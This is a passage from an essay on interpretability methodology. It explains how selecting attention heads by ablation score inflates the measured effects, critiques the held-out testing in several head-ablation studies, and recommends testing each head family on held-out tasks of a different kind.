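If researchers select heads because ablating them harms a task, then ablate the same heads on the same prompts, some damage is guaranteed. Suppose they choose the top 5 per cent of heads by a normally distributed ablation score. Those heads will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean even if the scores are pure noise. On new prompts, their expected average is only

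$$2.06 \times \text{reliability},$$

in the same units. With a reliability of 0.5, half of the apparent effect disappears. Quirke's 13 selective sets come from the screen that chose the heads for their selectivity, so new prompts would probably give somewhat lower figures.

Testing a family on new prompts of the same kind removes the effect of noise but not the effect of a shared format. The main masking tests in *Cognitive Mirrors* used new questions but kept the original step-by-step format and labeling system.

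The paper also reports two tests outside that format. Masking Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics heads lowered its accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 82 to 38 per cent, and masking its retrieval heads lowered its accuracy on 49 questions about short passages from 57 per cent to zero. But the mathematics problems come from GSM8K, one of the five collections the researchers used to find the heads. The tests also had no random controls, and the researchers did not mask each family on the other family's task, so the damage might not be specific.

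Yin and Steinhardt took more care to separate selection from testing. They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the effects of ablation on 19 others. Feucht and colleagues went further. They selected concept heads for copying names, then tested them on translation, which requires a different output. Their prediction could easily have failed, since they hadn't selected the heads for helping with translation.

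For each family, the table should therefore include at least one column that tests the family's own function on a held-out task of a different kind. The researchers should also write down which tasks they expect each ablation to harm and which they expect it to spare. The table can still miss functions that none of its tasks measure, such as the second operation in the four-head example.
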